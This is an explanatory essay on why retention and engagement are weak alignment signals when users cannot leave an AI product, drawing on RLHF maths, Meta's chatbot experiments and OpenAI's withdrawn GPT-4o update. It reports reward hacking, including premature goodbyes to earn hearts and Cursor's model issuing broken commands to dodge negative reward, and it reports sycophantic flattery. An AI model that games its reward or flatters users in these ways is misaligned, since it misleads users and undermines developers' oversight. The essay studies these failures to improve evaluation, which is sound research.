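# User feedback as an alignment signal when users cannot leave

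## The signals, and what it means to be unable to leave

In AI development, user feedback is what a company learns from its product's users through their ratings, their messages, and whether they return. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and office assistants, and to decide which version of a model to release. They usually take it as evidence that the product serves its users. This assumes that people would stop using a product that served them badly, but some users cannot stop, and others would lose something by stopping.

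In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began to record how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week, and it told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption", according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Two people familiar with the change called some of the tools "broken slop generators". One of them, whom the rule did not affect, said they would "quit immediately" if it ever did. A manager who shares that opinion but wants the promotion will log in anyway, and the firm will count them as a regular adopter. Nobody could tell this manager from a colleague who finds the tools indispensable by looking at log-ins alone.

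Other employers have similar rules. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* that KPMG now weighs AI use in annual reviews and that Amazon's home-security business, Ring, asks staff who apply for promotion to explain how they use AI. According to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), some workplaces require employees to use a set number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers measure a model's work) or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms. It is harder to say how many people work under such rules. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026, but that figure does not separate willing users from reluctant ones.

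Software makers give employers tools to measure use. Microsoft, for example, offers a dashboard to companies whose staff use its assistant, Copilot. An employee counts as an "active" user after one intentional action in 28 days, and as a "returning" user after at least one action in each of two successive periods. Microsoft suggests that the number of actions per user helps an employer judge how far people have come to rely on the assistant. That number includes the prompt but not what the employee did next, such as copying a summary into a document or ignoring it, so the adoption page counts both cases the same way. The dashboard also has a page for survey results, which employers can use to find out what staff think.

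### How a model learns from approval

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but not reliably helpful or truthful. Developers therefore train it further using human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the pattern for later work.

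The developers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is there largely to save money, because the developer needs far fewer humans once the model can predict their approval.

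The mathematics of the comparison step is short, and one feature of it matters later. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual model, in which every answer has a hidden score $r$ and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, adding ten points to every answer to a request would not change them. A rater who picks the less bad of two useless answers therefore leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers.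 A plain comparison doesn't let the rater reject both answers, so in that narrow sense the rater cannot leave either. The developer has to learn from some other source whether the answers were any good.

### Three kinds of signal and two uses for them

Ouyang and colleagues' raters were paid for their judgements. Ordinary users supply judgements too, mostly without realising it. Google PAIR's design guide *Feedback + Control* separates what users say deliberately from what a company infers from logs of their behaviour. Deliberate feedback, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating or a written comment, is called explicit feedback. Logged behaviour is worth dividing further into engagement, which is the measured amount of use, such as messages sent or session length, and retention, which is the share of users still active after a set period. The two can differ, since one person may spend four hours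 with an assistant on one desperate evening and never open it again, while another asks it one question a month for years.

All of these signals need interpreting. Google PAIR warns that a person who interacts with something may not want more of it, because they may be trying to dismiss it or acting on a passing curiosity. Developers know that hours of use are ambiguous, and some say they prefer to measure retention for that reason. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That inference is sensible for someone who chose ChatGPT last week and could drop it tomorrow, but much weaker for someone whose employer checks that they use it.

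The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an unsatisfactory product, exit and voice. Exit means ceasing to use the product, and voice means trying to change it from within, for instance by complaining. Explicit feedback is a form of voice, and retention measures how many people have not exited.

Developers use the signals for training and oversight. In training, the signal becomes part of the score that the model learns to raise. In oversight, people look at the signal to decide whether to release a model and, after release, whether something has gone wrong. OpenAI used signals in both ways in spring 2025 for an update of its model GPT-4o. The company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards, then consulted ratings and usage patterns from a small trial before launching the update, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*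 (2025). The update flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

A bad signal does different damage in training and in oversight. In training, it shapes how the model behaves towards everybody, including people who never gave feedback. In oversight, the model may be no worse than before, but the people responsible for it fail to notice a fault. Some signals also suit one use better than the other. A thumbs-down applies to one answer, so a developer can turn it into a reward fairly easily. Retention describes a person's use over weeks or months and is hard to trace to any particular answer, so it suits oversight better than training.

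### What keeps people from leaving

Four barriers account for most of the cases that matter here.

A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data, skill or relationships by moving to an alternative. For example, someone who changes banks has to redirect their salary, set up their standing orders again and update their saved card details. Even if the new bank is better, switching is worthwhile only if the improvement outweighs that trouble.

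A product has a network effect when its value to one user depends on how many other people use it. Suppose the parents of a school class arrange everything in one messaging app. A parent who dislikes the app can delete it in a minute, but will then miss the change of date for the school trip. The parent stays because the other parents use the app, and one parent leaving would not make it easier for the others to leave. Economists use the term lock-in when switching costs or network effects keep people with a product they would not choose if they were starting afresh.

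Bundling means selling or supplying one product together with another that people already need. For example, a household may pay for a word processor and a spreadsheet, and the developer then adds an AI assistant to both. Refusing the assistant may mean giving up the word processor. Even if the household can ignore the assistant, cancellations are no longer a reliable measure of what users think of it, because hardly anyone will cancel software they need over a feature they don't want. Engagement can remain a more useful signal under bundling if the developer counts it carefully. Microsoft, for example, counts an automatically generated summary as a use of Copilot only if the person looked at it.

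The last barrier is the usage mandate, where an employer or institution requires people to use a tool, often with a minimum amount of use. A pupil whose teacher accepts homework only through one website is under a mandate, and so is the manager at Accenture. Someone stuck with a bank or a messaging app can at least use it less, which is a mild kind of exit that a developer could detect, but a required minimum takes away that option.

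Several barriers can keep the same user from leaving. An office worker's employer may require an assistant that came bundled with the email program. The worker may also have spent two years learning the assistant's quirks, and may work on files that only colleagues with the same software can edit comfortably.

### Captivity comes in degrees

A captive user is a person who cannot leave a product, or for whom leaving is worse than staying. Almost all captive users are of the second kind. The Accenture manager, for example, can decline to log in and forgo promotion, or resign. The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those who handle US federal contracts, so two people with the same job title and tools may face quite different consequences for not using them. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter policy at a medical-device company in China, which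 demanded at least 200 queries a month from each of roughly 5,000 employees. The company threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short about 2% of average monthly pay, though an employee could in principle accept the fine.

Whether dissatisfied users leave depends on how large the barrier is compared with their grievance. If changing assistants would take someone a week of work, they will put up with many small annoyances, though probably not with an assistant that loses their files. A developer who sees this person stay learns only that the alternative is not enough better to justify a week of work. The higher the barrier, the worse the service can be without users leaving. The same product may have users facing barriers of every size, and an average across all of them combines people whose staying is informative with people who would stay through much worse service.

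Captivity is also distinct from dissatisfaction. Many people who cannot leave would not want to, and a mandate may introduce someone to a tool they come to like. Satisfied and miserable captives both stay, so the retention figure does not distinguish between them.

### Users, buyers and developers

When a model is used in an office, three parties are involved, so "the user" can no longer stand for whoever the product is meant to please, as it has so far. The user types the requests, the buyer pays for the licences and sets the rules, and the developer builds and trains the model. A person trying out a free chatbot at home deals directly with the developer, but an employee gets access through an employer, who is usually the one who can cancel the contract.

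Ouyang and colleagues recognised this difficulty early. Their model learned from requests from OpenAI's customers, so it learned in part what those customers valued. Their paper notes that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, "which is not necessarily what end-users want". At work, the buyer's interest may be different. A company that has paid for thousands of licences wants them used, and the executives who approved the purchase may want this strongly. High adoption reassures those executives and pleases the developer, who hopes for a renewal, but neither has to use the tool all day.

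The buyer's decisions still have some value as evidence. An employer that can change suppliers, and that checks whether the work has improved, may put effective pressure on a developer on its staff's behalf. But a renewed contract is evidence of the buyer's satisfaction, and it reflects users' experience only as far as the buyer has looked into it. The employer can also be the developer. Accenture's required tools include its own AI Refinery, and the Chinese company built its assistant on top of another firm's model. An employer in this position has an interest in high log-in counts and also does the counting.

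### Why this is not just Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In training from human feedback, the target is the reward model's score. Liu and colleagues note that a language model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses without really improving, and that developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. OpenAI's flattering update seems to be a related problem. The company gave users' approval more weight in training, and the resulting model was better at winning approval. Most of those users were free to leave, so being unable to leave had little to do with the problem.

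When users cannot leave, a signal can stop being useful even before anyone optimises it. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 100 people who are free to leave, 90 stay with a good assistant and 60 with a bad one. Retention is then a useful guide to quality. Now suppose an employer's rule keeps 98 of the same people with the good assistant and 97 with the bad one. The counts are accurate, and nobody has gamed them or trained a model on them, but the gap has shrunk from 30 points to one, so retention is no longer a useful guide to quality.

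Both problems can occur at once, and under a quota they often will. An employee who pads the total with pointless queries is an example of Goodhart's law. But the count is no better a guide to the views of someone who submits only genuine queries and wishes the tool were gone, even though that person is not gaming it. A developer worried about Goodhart's law can keep a measure out of training and reserve it for oversight, but this does not help if the measure was already uninformative when it was collected.

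Feedback from captive users can still be informative. When people are free to leave, the angriest may go without complaining, and later ratings come from those who remain. Captive users are still there to complain, and their thumbs-down on a plainly wrong answer may be as informative as anyone's, provided they still bother to click it and do not fear who might see. Retention is not informative in this setting, because captive users stay whether or not they are satisfied. The signals therefore probably do not fail together or for the same reasons, and the practical question is which of them stay valid when users cannot leave, and under what conditions.

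## How user feedback enters training and release decisions

Companies seldom publish how they turn users' reactions into training rewards or release decisions. Meta has published two detailed accounts, and OpenAI had to explain itself after an update went wrong in public. In all three cases, the company looked at whether people came back. One Meta team used this information to choose which reaction to train on, and another made frequent use the goal of a product. OpenAI used this information to help decide which version of ChatGPT to release.

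### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a language model to earn more of these hearts. They reasoned that paid raters, who follow guidelines written by researchers, may not care about the same things as the product's users.

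Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. At Meta's scale that is still enough to train on, but it doesn't show what users who didn't react thought, a problem discussed in a later section. The team also wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative and that correlated with long-term satisfaction. To check the correlation, they looked at people's reactions on their first day with the chatbot and whether the same people were still active 8 to 14 days later.

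Users whose heart ratio on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08), where the odds are the chance that a user stays divided by the chance that they don't. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds (1.05), and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds (0.93). The team chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link to staying.

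These relationships are weak. Suppose half of all new users stay. An 8% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 52%, and it takes a ten-point difference in a rare reaction to produce that increase. The team allowed for how many requests people made on the first day, but a cheerful person may both give more hearts and come back, whatever the chatbot writes. The figures therefore don't show that a more lovable chatbot would keep more people. Han and colleagues used retention only as a test for choosing another signal, not for training, and they warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model.

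The team then built a reward model. They collected a million examples from real conversations, each with an answer, up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and a label of 1 if the user gave a heart or 0 if not. They included extra examples with hearts so that 10% of the total were positive. The reward model learned from these examples to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But the label 0 covers both users who hated an answer and users who were happy with it but didn't give a heart.

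The team read the high-scoring answers and found warm, encouraging messages, many of them farewells. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the feedback reward.

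Han and colleagues also proposed using the reward model to screen new models before release. They ran ten earlier models on the same 10,000 requests and compared the reward model's predicted hearts with the changes Meta had seen in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. A developer could therefore block a model predicted to earn fewer hearts before any user tried it. They add that developers should do this only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since hearts mostly reflect a positive tone.

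For the training itself, they combined three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both learned from paid annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three, with at least a million requests for each. Han and colleagues report these results:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
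|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million answers and is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because the calculation treats every request as independent, even though one person may send dozens.

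The team describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between such scores are meaningful. By the formula in the previous section, the 0.25-point gap means a rater would pick the baseline's answer over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. That is a real loss, though someone using the chatbot for an afternoon might not notice it. Safety violations, measured on requests designed to provoke them, rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions.

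The goodbyes were easier to notice. Users tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, with phrases like "bye, sending love!", in conversations that weren't over. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version wished them a fantastic day and repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a flaw in the reward without doing the job better.

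Meta chose hearts as a signal partly because the users who gave them came back. Oddly, the published results of the live test cover hearts but leave retention for future work, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the chatbot that received more hearts kept more users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone matters a lot.

### Engagement as the goal of a product

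Another team at Meta did not need a stand-in for engagement, because engagement was what it wanted. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They give their goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth", and they define both:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{periods in which user } i \text{ was active}}{\text{periods in the test}}$$

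$$\text{depth}=\frac{\text{total use by everyone}}{\text{number of people with any use}}$$

If the periods are days, a person who chats on three days of a seven-day test adds 3/7 to the sum for breadth. Breadth rises when people come back, so it is closely related to retention. Depth leaves out anyone who didn't use the characters at all, so it can be misleading by itself. If ten people send 100 messages a week and ten send two, the average is 51. If a worse model drives away all ten light users, the average among those remaining rises to 100. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense to read the two together.

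The team could not train directly on engagement because nobody can calculate how a small adjustment inside a model will change next week's engagement. Instead, paid annotators chose the more engaging answer from each pair, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team then trained a new version against that reward model, checked it, and gave it to about 10% of users for a week while another 10% kept the old one. They used what they learned in the next round.

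Of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased both measures. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team used the same kind of test to make other choices. It replaced one training algorithm with another after the new one raised breadth by 1.5% in a test, and it calls letting characters send pictures unprompted the main driver of engagement in one version. The whole process aimed to increase engagement, and the team judged each release by it, although engagement was never a direct input to the reward model.

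The eighth version, V12, shows why the live test was worth running. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored V12's answers higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions had usually reached 50–65%. On internal test conversations, V12's win rate fell to 43.7%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that people didn't enjoy, and the characters were also using far more emojis. Meta's users were free to chat less, and some did. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

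Meta also had plenty of direct reactions from these users, and the team tried to learn from them. They trained models to predict whether a user would carry on within ten minutes, leave a heart, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. Nie and colleagues found several biases in these signals:

- People often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and save it for the answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs therefore favours wordy answers over useful questions.
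- People often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the reward favours flattery. Han and colleagues ran into the same problem with hearts.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs a great deal between, say, romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.
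- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction, so an answer may get credit for something that happened several messages before.

The team concluded that these predictions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, where a model can keep moving towards whatever a flawed reward overrates. They kept two of them, the chance of continuing and the chance of a thumbs-up, to help rank several answers that the model writes to the same message. The best answer becomes a training example, so the signals affect the next version only by selecting among answers that existing models already write.

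This is more cautious than what Han and colleagues did a year earlier, when they put predicted hearts directly into the reward and kept the weight low to limit the damage. Both teams recognize the problem that users' reactions depend on much besides the quality of the answer.

The engagement gains are convincing as measurements of use, at least over a week. A seven-day test can't separate lasting appeal from novelty, or time users enjoyed from time they regret. Nie and colleagues also tracked safety and whether characters kept to their descriptions. Violations of those descriptions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions. None of the reported measures records whether users thought their time was well spent.

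### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, is the best-known failure of this kind. The two main accounts of it are the company's own and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

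ChatGPT began as a research demonstration, and OpenAI did not always track its audience closely. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the reporters that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, and that some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

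For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and gave the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to a sample of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Retention was thus part of the release decision, along with users' ratings.

Ratings had also shaped HH during training. OpenAI said the new thumbs reward was only one of several changes, along with better use of memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

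The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it did too much to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against good test scores and happy trial users, and launched. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

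The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately, and one of them got it to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Ratings and return rates from the trial had not stopped the release, but by Sunday the complaints had led OpenAI to decide to withdraw the update. That night the company changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

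The rollback only partly fixed the problem. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had included it among the recent updates that were "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Public complaints work well against ridiculous behavior but may work less well against milder flattery that most people either don't notice or quite like.

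In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The value of this change depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction. HH did well on both immediate approval and daily return, so a company that judged satisfaction by whether people came back might have made the same mistake, at least over the length of a trial.

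Some evidence suggests that heavy use can go with harm. OpenAI and researchers at MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Perhaps heavy use made them unhappy, or perhaps unhappy people turned to the chatbot more. Either way, it would be a mistake to read their frequent use as a sign that the product was doing them good.

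OpenAI's more useful promise was to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when trial users' responses looked good.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

The damage in such cases can seem out of proportion to the cause. People have a mild liking for agreement, and the model turns into a flatterer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this mathematically. They start from the standard description of what training with a reward model does. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original chance that the model gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, then after ideal training the chance is

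$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer pushes for reward and $Z$ makes the chances add up to one. Now take a user who holds a false belief, and suppose the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Suppose also that agreeing answers all score one point higher than correcting ones. With $\beta=1$, the trained model agrees 54% of the time. With $\beta=2$ it agrees 76% of the time. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the pressure has changed.

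The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed with the false belief. If it agreed only once in a thousand answers, the same training with $\beta=2$ raises that to about seven in a thousand. Amplification is therefore worst on questions where the original model already gave mixed answers.

The extra reward for agreement comes from the people who supply the judgements. Shapira and colleagues compare pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If the raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive on average across all such pairs, the reward model will also favour agreement. Because this is an average, a few very strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

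To see how common the problem is, they wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As they generated more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. So learning from human preferences makes a model more truthful on most of these questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

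Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks the question judges the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour an answer that confirms it. An independent rater may not have the same misconception. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked, so if this conjecture is right, replacing paid raters with users has a drawback that Han and colleagues did not consider when they argued for it.

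### What developers say about engagement now

Since the GPT-4o episode, developers have been more explicit about what they don't want to maximise. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements, its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) included the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In August 2025 the company had written that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but it also counted return visits in ChatGPT's favour. OpenAI still presents frequent use as good news. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT more often as "deepened" use, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo of October 2025, discussed in a later section, set a target for daily users.

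A policy against maximising time spent is worth having, especially for a company about to sell advertising, but it would not have stopped HH, which did well on daily return. Targeting daily return instead of time spent protects users only if flattery makes them stay longer without making them come back more often, and the reporting on HH suggests that flattery can bring them back.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that advertising would create an incentive to maximise how long people spend with the company's assistant, Claude, and how often they return. It says these measures "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful". This argument doesn't establish which figures Anthropic's staff look at before a release. The company has published one measurement that doesn't depend on users' approval, so it can include sycophancy that a satisfied user might never report. In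 a study quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Meanwhile, other developers have linked training much more closely to users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns user responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the rewards reflect signals such as whether a programmer kept a suggested edit or sent an annoyed follow-up message, and each new version must pass a set of tests before release. In Cursor's results, as summarised in daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied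 follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

Cursor also had trouble with reward hacking. Its Composer model learned to issue broken commands to avoid a negative reward, and to ask unnecessary questions to put off edits that a programmer might reject. Meta's teams had the opposite problem. Thumbs and hearts discouraged questions, because a question delayed the answer that would earn a reaction. Neither company's signal is a reliable guide to whether a question was a good one.

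Developers also use retention as supporting evidence that a change was an improvement. *SERM* (2026) reports that a new model for a search system cut negative feedback by 1.2% in a live test, while the share of users still active after 14 days rose by 0.036%. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap is expected, because people complain about a bad search result far more readily than they give up the search engine. Even when people can leave a product, an improvement may change retention so little that only a very large test can detect it.

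### What changes when users cannot leave

Meta's users, like most of ChatGPT's, were free to stop using the chatbots. Someone might find it hard to give up WhatsApp because their family is on it, but nothing obliges them to chat with an AI character there. The needless goodbyes and the flattery therefore appeared under fairly favourable conditions, and they serve as a baseline for systems that users cannot leave. Giving users an easy way out would not by itself prevent either behaviour.

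Users' inability to leave would cause additional problems, which depend on how the developer uses retention. If Han and colleagues had tried to choose their signal in an office where everyone had to use the chatbot daily, almost everybody would still have been active in the second week, so they could hardly have learned from the comparison which reaction went with satisfaction.

The loss would have been more serious for Nie and colleagues. The reward model rated V12 highly, and the team discovered its mistake because people chatted less. If those people had been employees with a quota of messages to send, the quota would have hidden some or all of the decline, and V12 might have looked like another success.

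In the OpenAI case, HH looked good partly because users returned daily. Requiring everyone to use it every day would have removed that misleading signal, but the thumbs-up ratings would still have been in the training data and the trial results. The correction came from people who were willing to ridicule the product in public, which employees may be reluctant to do if their boss chose it.

Cursor's signals might be more reliable when users can't leave the product. A programmer whose employer insists on the tool can still delete a bad edit, and has a good reason to, since they will probably have to fix the code otherwise. That signal requires only that users be free to reject a particular answer.

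## What a decision to stay reveals about quality

A user's return to a product is evidence of quality only if the user would have been less likely to return to a bad one. Researchers in both machine learning and economics have found that how much a choice reveals about a person depends on what else the person could have done.

### Choices and the options behind them

A person's choice set consists of the options they could really have taken. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put it at the centre of a general formula for learning what people want from what they do. They were thinking of robots, but the formula applies to any observed choice. If each option $c$ would give the person a reward $r(c)$, the probability that they choose $c^*$ from the choice set $C$ is

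$$P(c^*\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c^*)}}{\sum_{c\in C}e^{\beta r(c)}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost never make a mistake. The sum in the denominator runs over every option in the choice set, so the probability of a choice depends on the options the person turned down as well as the one they took. An observer who is unsure about $r$ can then use Bayes' rule, multiplying their belief in each possible $r$ by the probability of the observed choice under that $r$ and rescaling the results to add up to one.

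Jeon and colleagues apply this to a person watching a robot that has an off switch. If the person presses the switch, the robot should infer that what it was about to do was worse than standing still. By the same reasoning, leaving the switch alone is mild evidence that the person approves. A developer who reads retention as approval makes the same inference about users who could have left but didn't.

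Without the switch, the person has only one option, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the probability is 1, whatever $r$ and $\beta$ are. An observer who knows that the person had no switch therefore multiplies every belief by 1 and learns nothing from seeing the robot carry on.

Some models of user behaviour assume that people can leave. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a paper on recommendation systems, models a person's rate of use as falling whenever the recommendations are too poor, and eventually reaching zero. This assumption is reasonable for someone choosing videos at home, but not for an employee with a quota.

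Economists also face a version of this problem, because they often know what people bought but not what else they could have bought. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) developed a method that assumes only that each person had some minimum number of options. If that minimum is one, the data don't narrow down what people prefer. The method can still work if the economist knows that at most a certain share of people had only one option, but the conclusions get weaker as that share grows.

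Suppose 95% of an assistant's users stay, but as many as 90% of all users may have been unable to leave. If 90% were unable to leave, then half of the remaining 10% left and half preferred to stay. If everyone could leave, 95% preferred to stay. The developer can conclude only that between 50% and 95% of the users who could leave preferred to stay. If as many as 95% of all users may have been unable to leave, the lower limit drops to zero.

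Limited choice sets seem to be common. Barseghyan and colleagues studied households' choices of car insurance deductible, the amount they would pay themselves after an accident. The model could explain more than three in four households' choices only if they had picked from fewer deductibles than the insurer offered. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) shows how much assumptions about choice sets can affect estimates of the share each of five brands would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, the leading brand had 29% when the calculation treated buyers' choice sets as known, but 10% when it allowed for choice sets the researchers couldn't see. The fourth-placed brand went from 17% to 50%, which put it first.

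### When the observer imagines an option

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) asked what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In one of their examples, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. If the robot's model assumes the shopper compared the two packets, the robot will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and paying more.

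They sorted such mistakes by two features. The first is whether the robot leaves out real options, adds imaginary ones, or does both. The second is whether the best option is really available to the person (classes with an A) or exists only in the robot's assumptions (classes with a B).

They tested each class in four gridworlds, which are simulated maps made of squares. A robot had to cross the map to a goal, and some squares contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to them, and the robot used it to infer how much the person minded lava and long journeys. It did this once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's next route was, by the person's true preferences, because of the wrong assumption. These are the averages over 24 runs per class:

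| Class | The robot's assumption about the options | Is the best option really available? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | A mixture | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | A mixture | No | 2.06 |

Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes makes the robot more confident of something that happens to be true. The median was zero in every class, so the typical mistake did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst almost 25.

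In one example of a disastrous inference, a person had to choose between two very bad routes and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered several shorter routes with less lava. The demonstrated route was the longest in this assumed set and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys, which was the opposite of the truth.

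A developer who wrongly assumes that users could leave takes their options to be {stay, leave} when they are really {stay}. If staying is better for the user anyway, the mistake belongs to class A2, and the developer reaches the right conclusion by luck. If leaving would be better, it belongs to class B2. In both cases, the developer sees a user who stayed and becomes more confident that the product is good.

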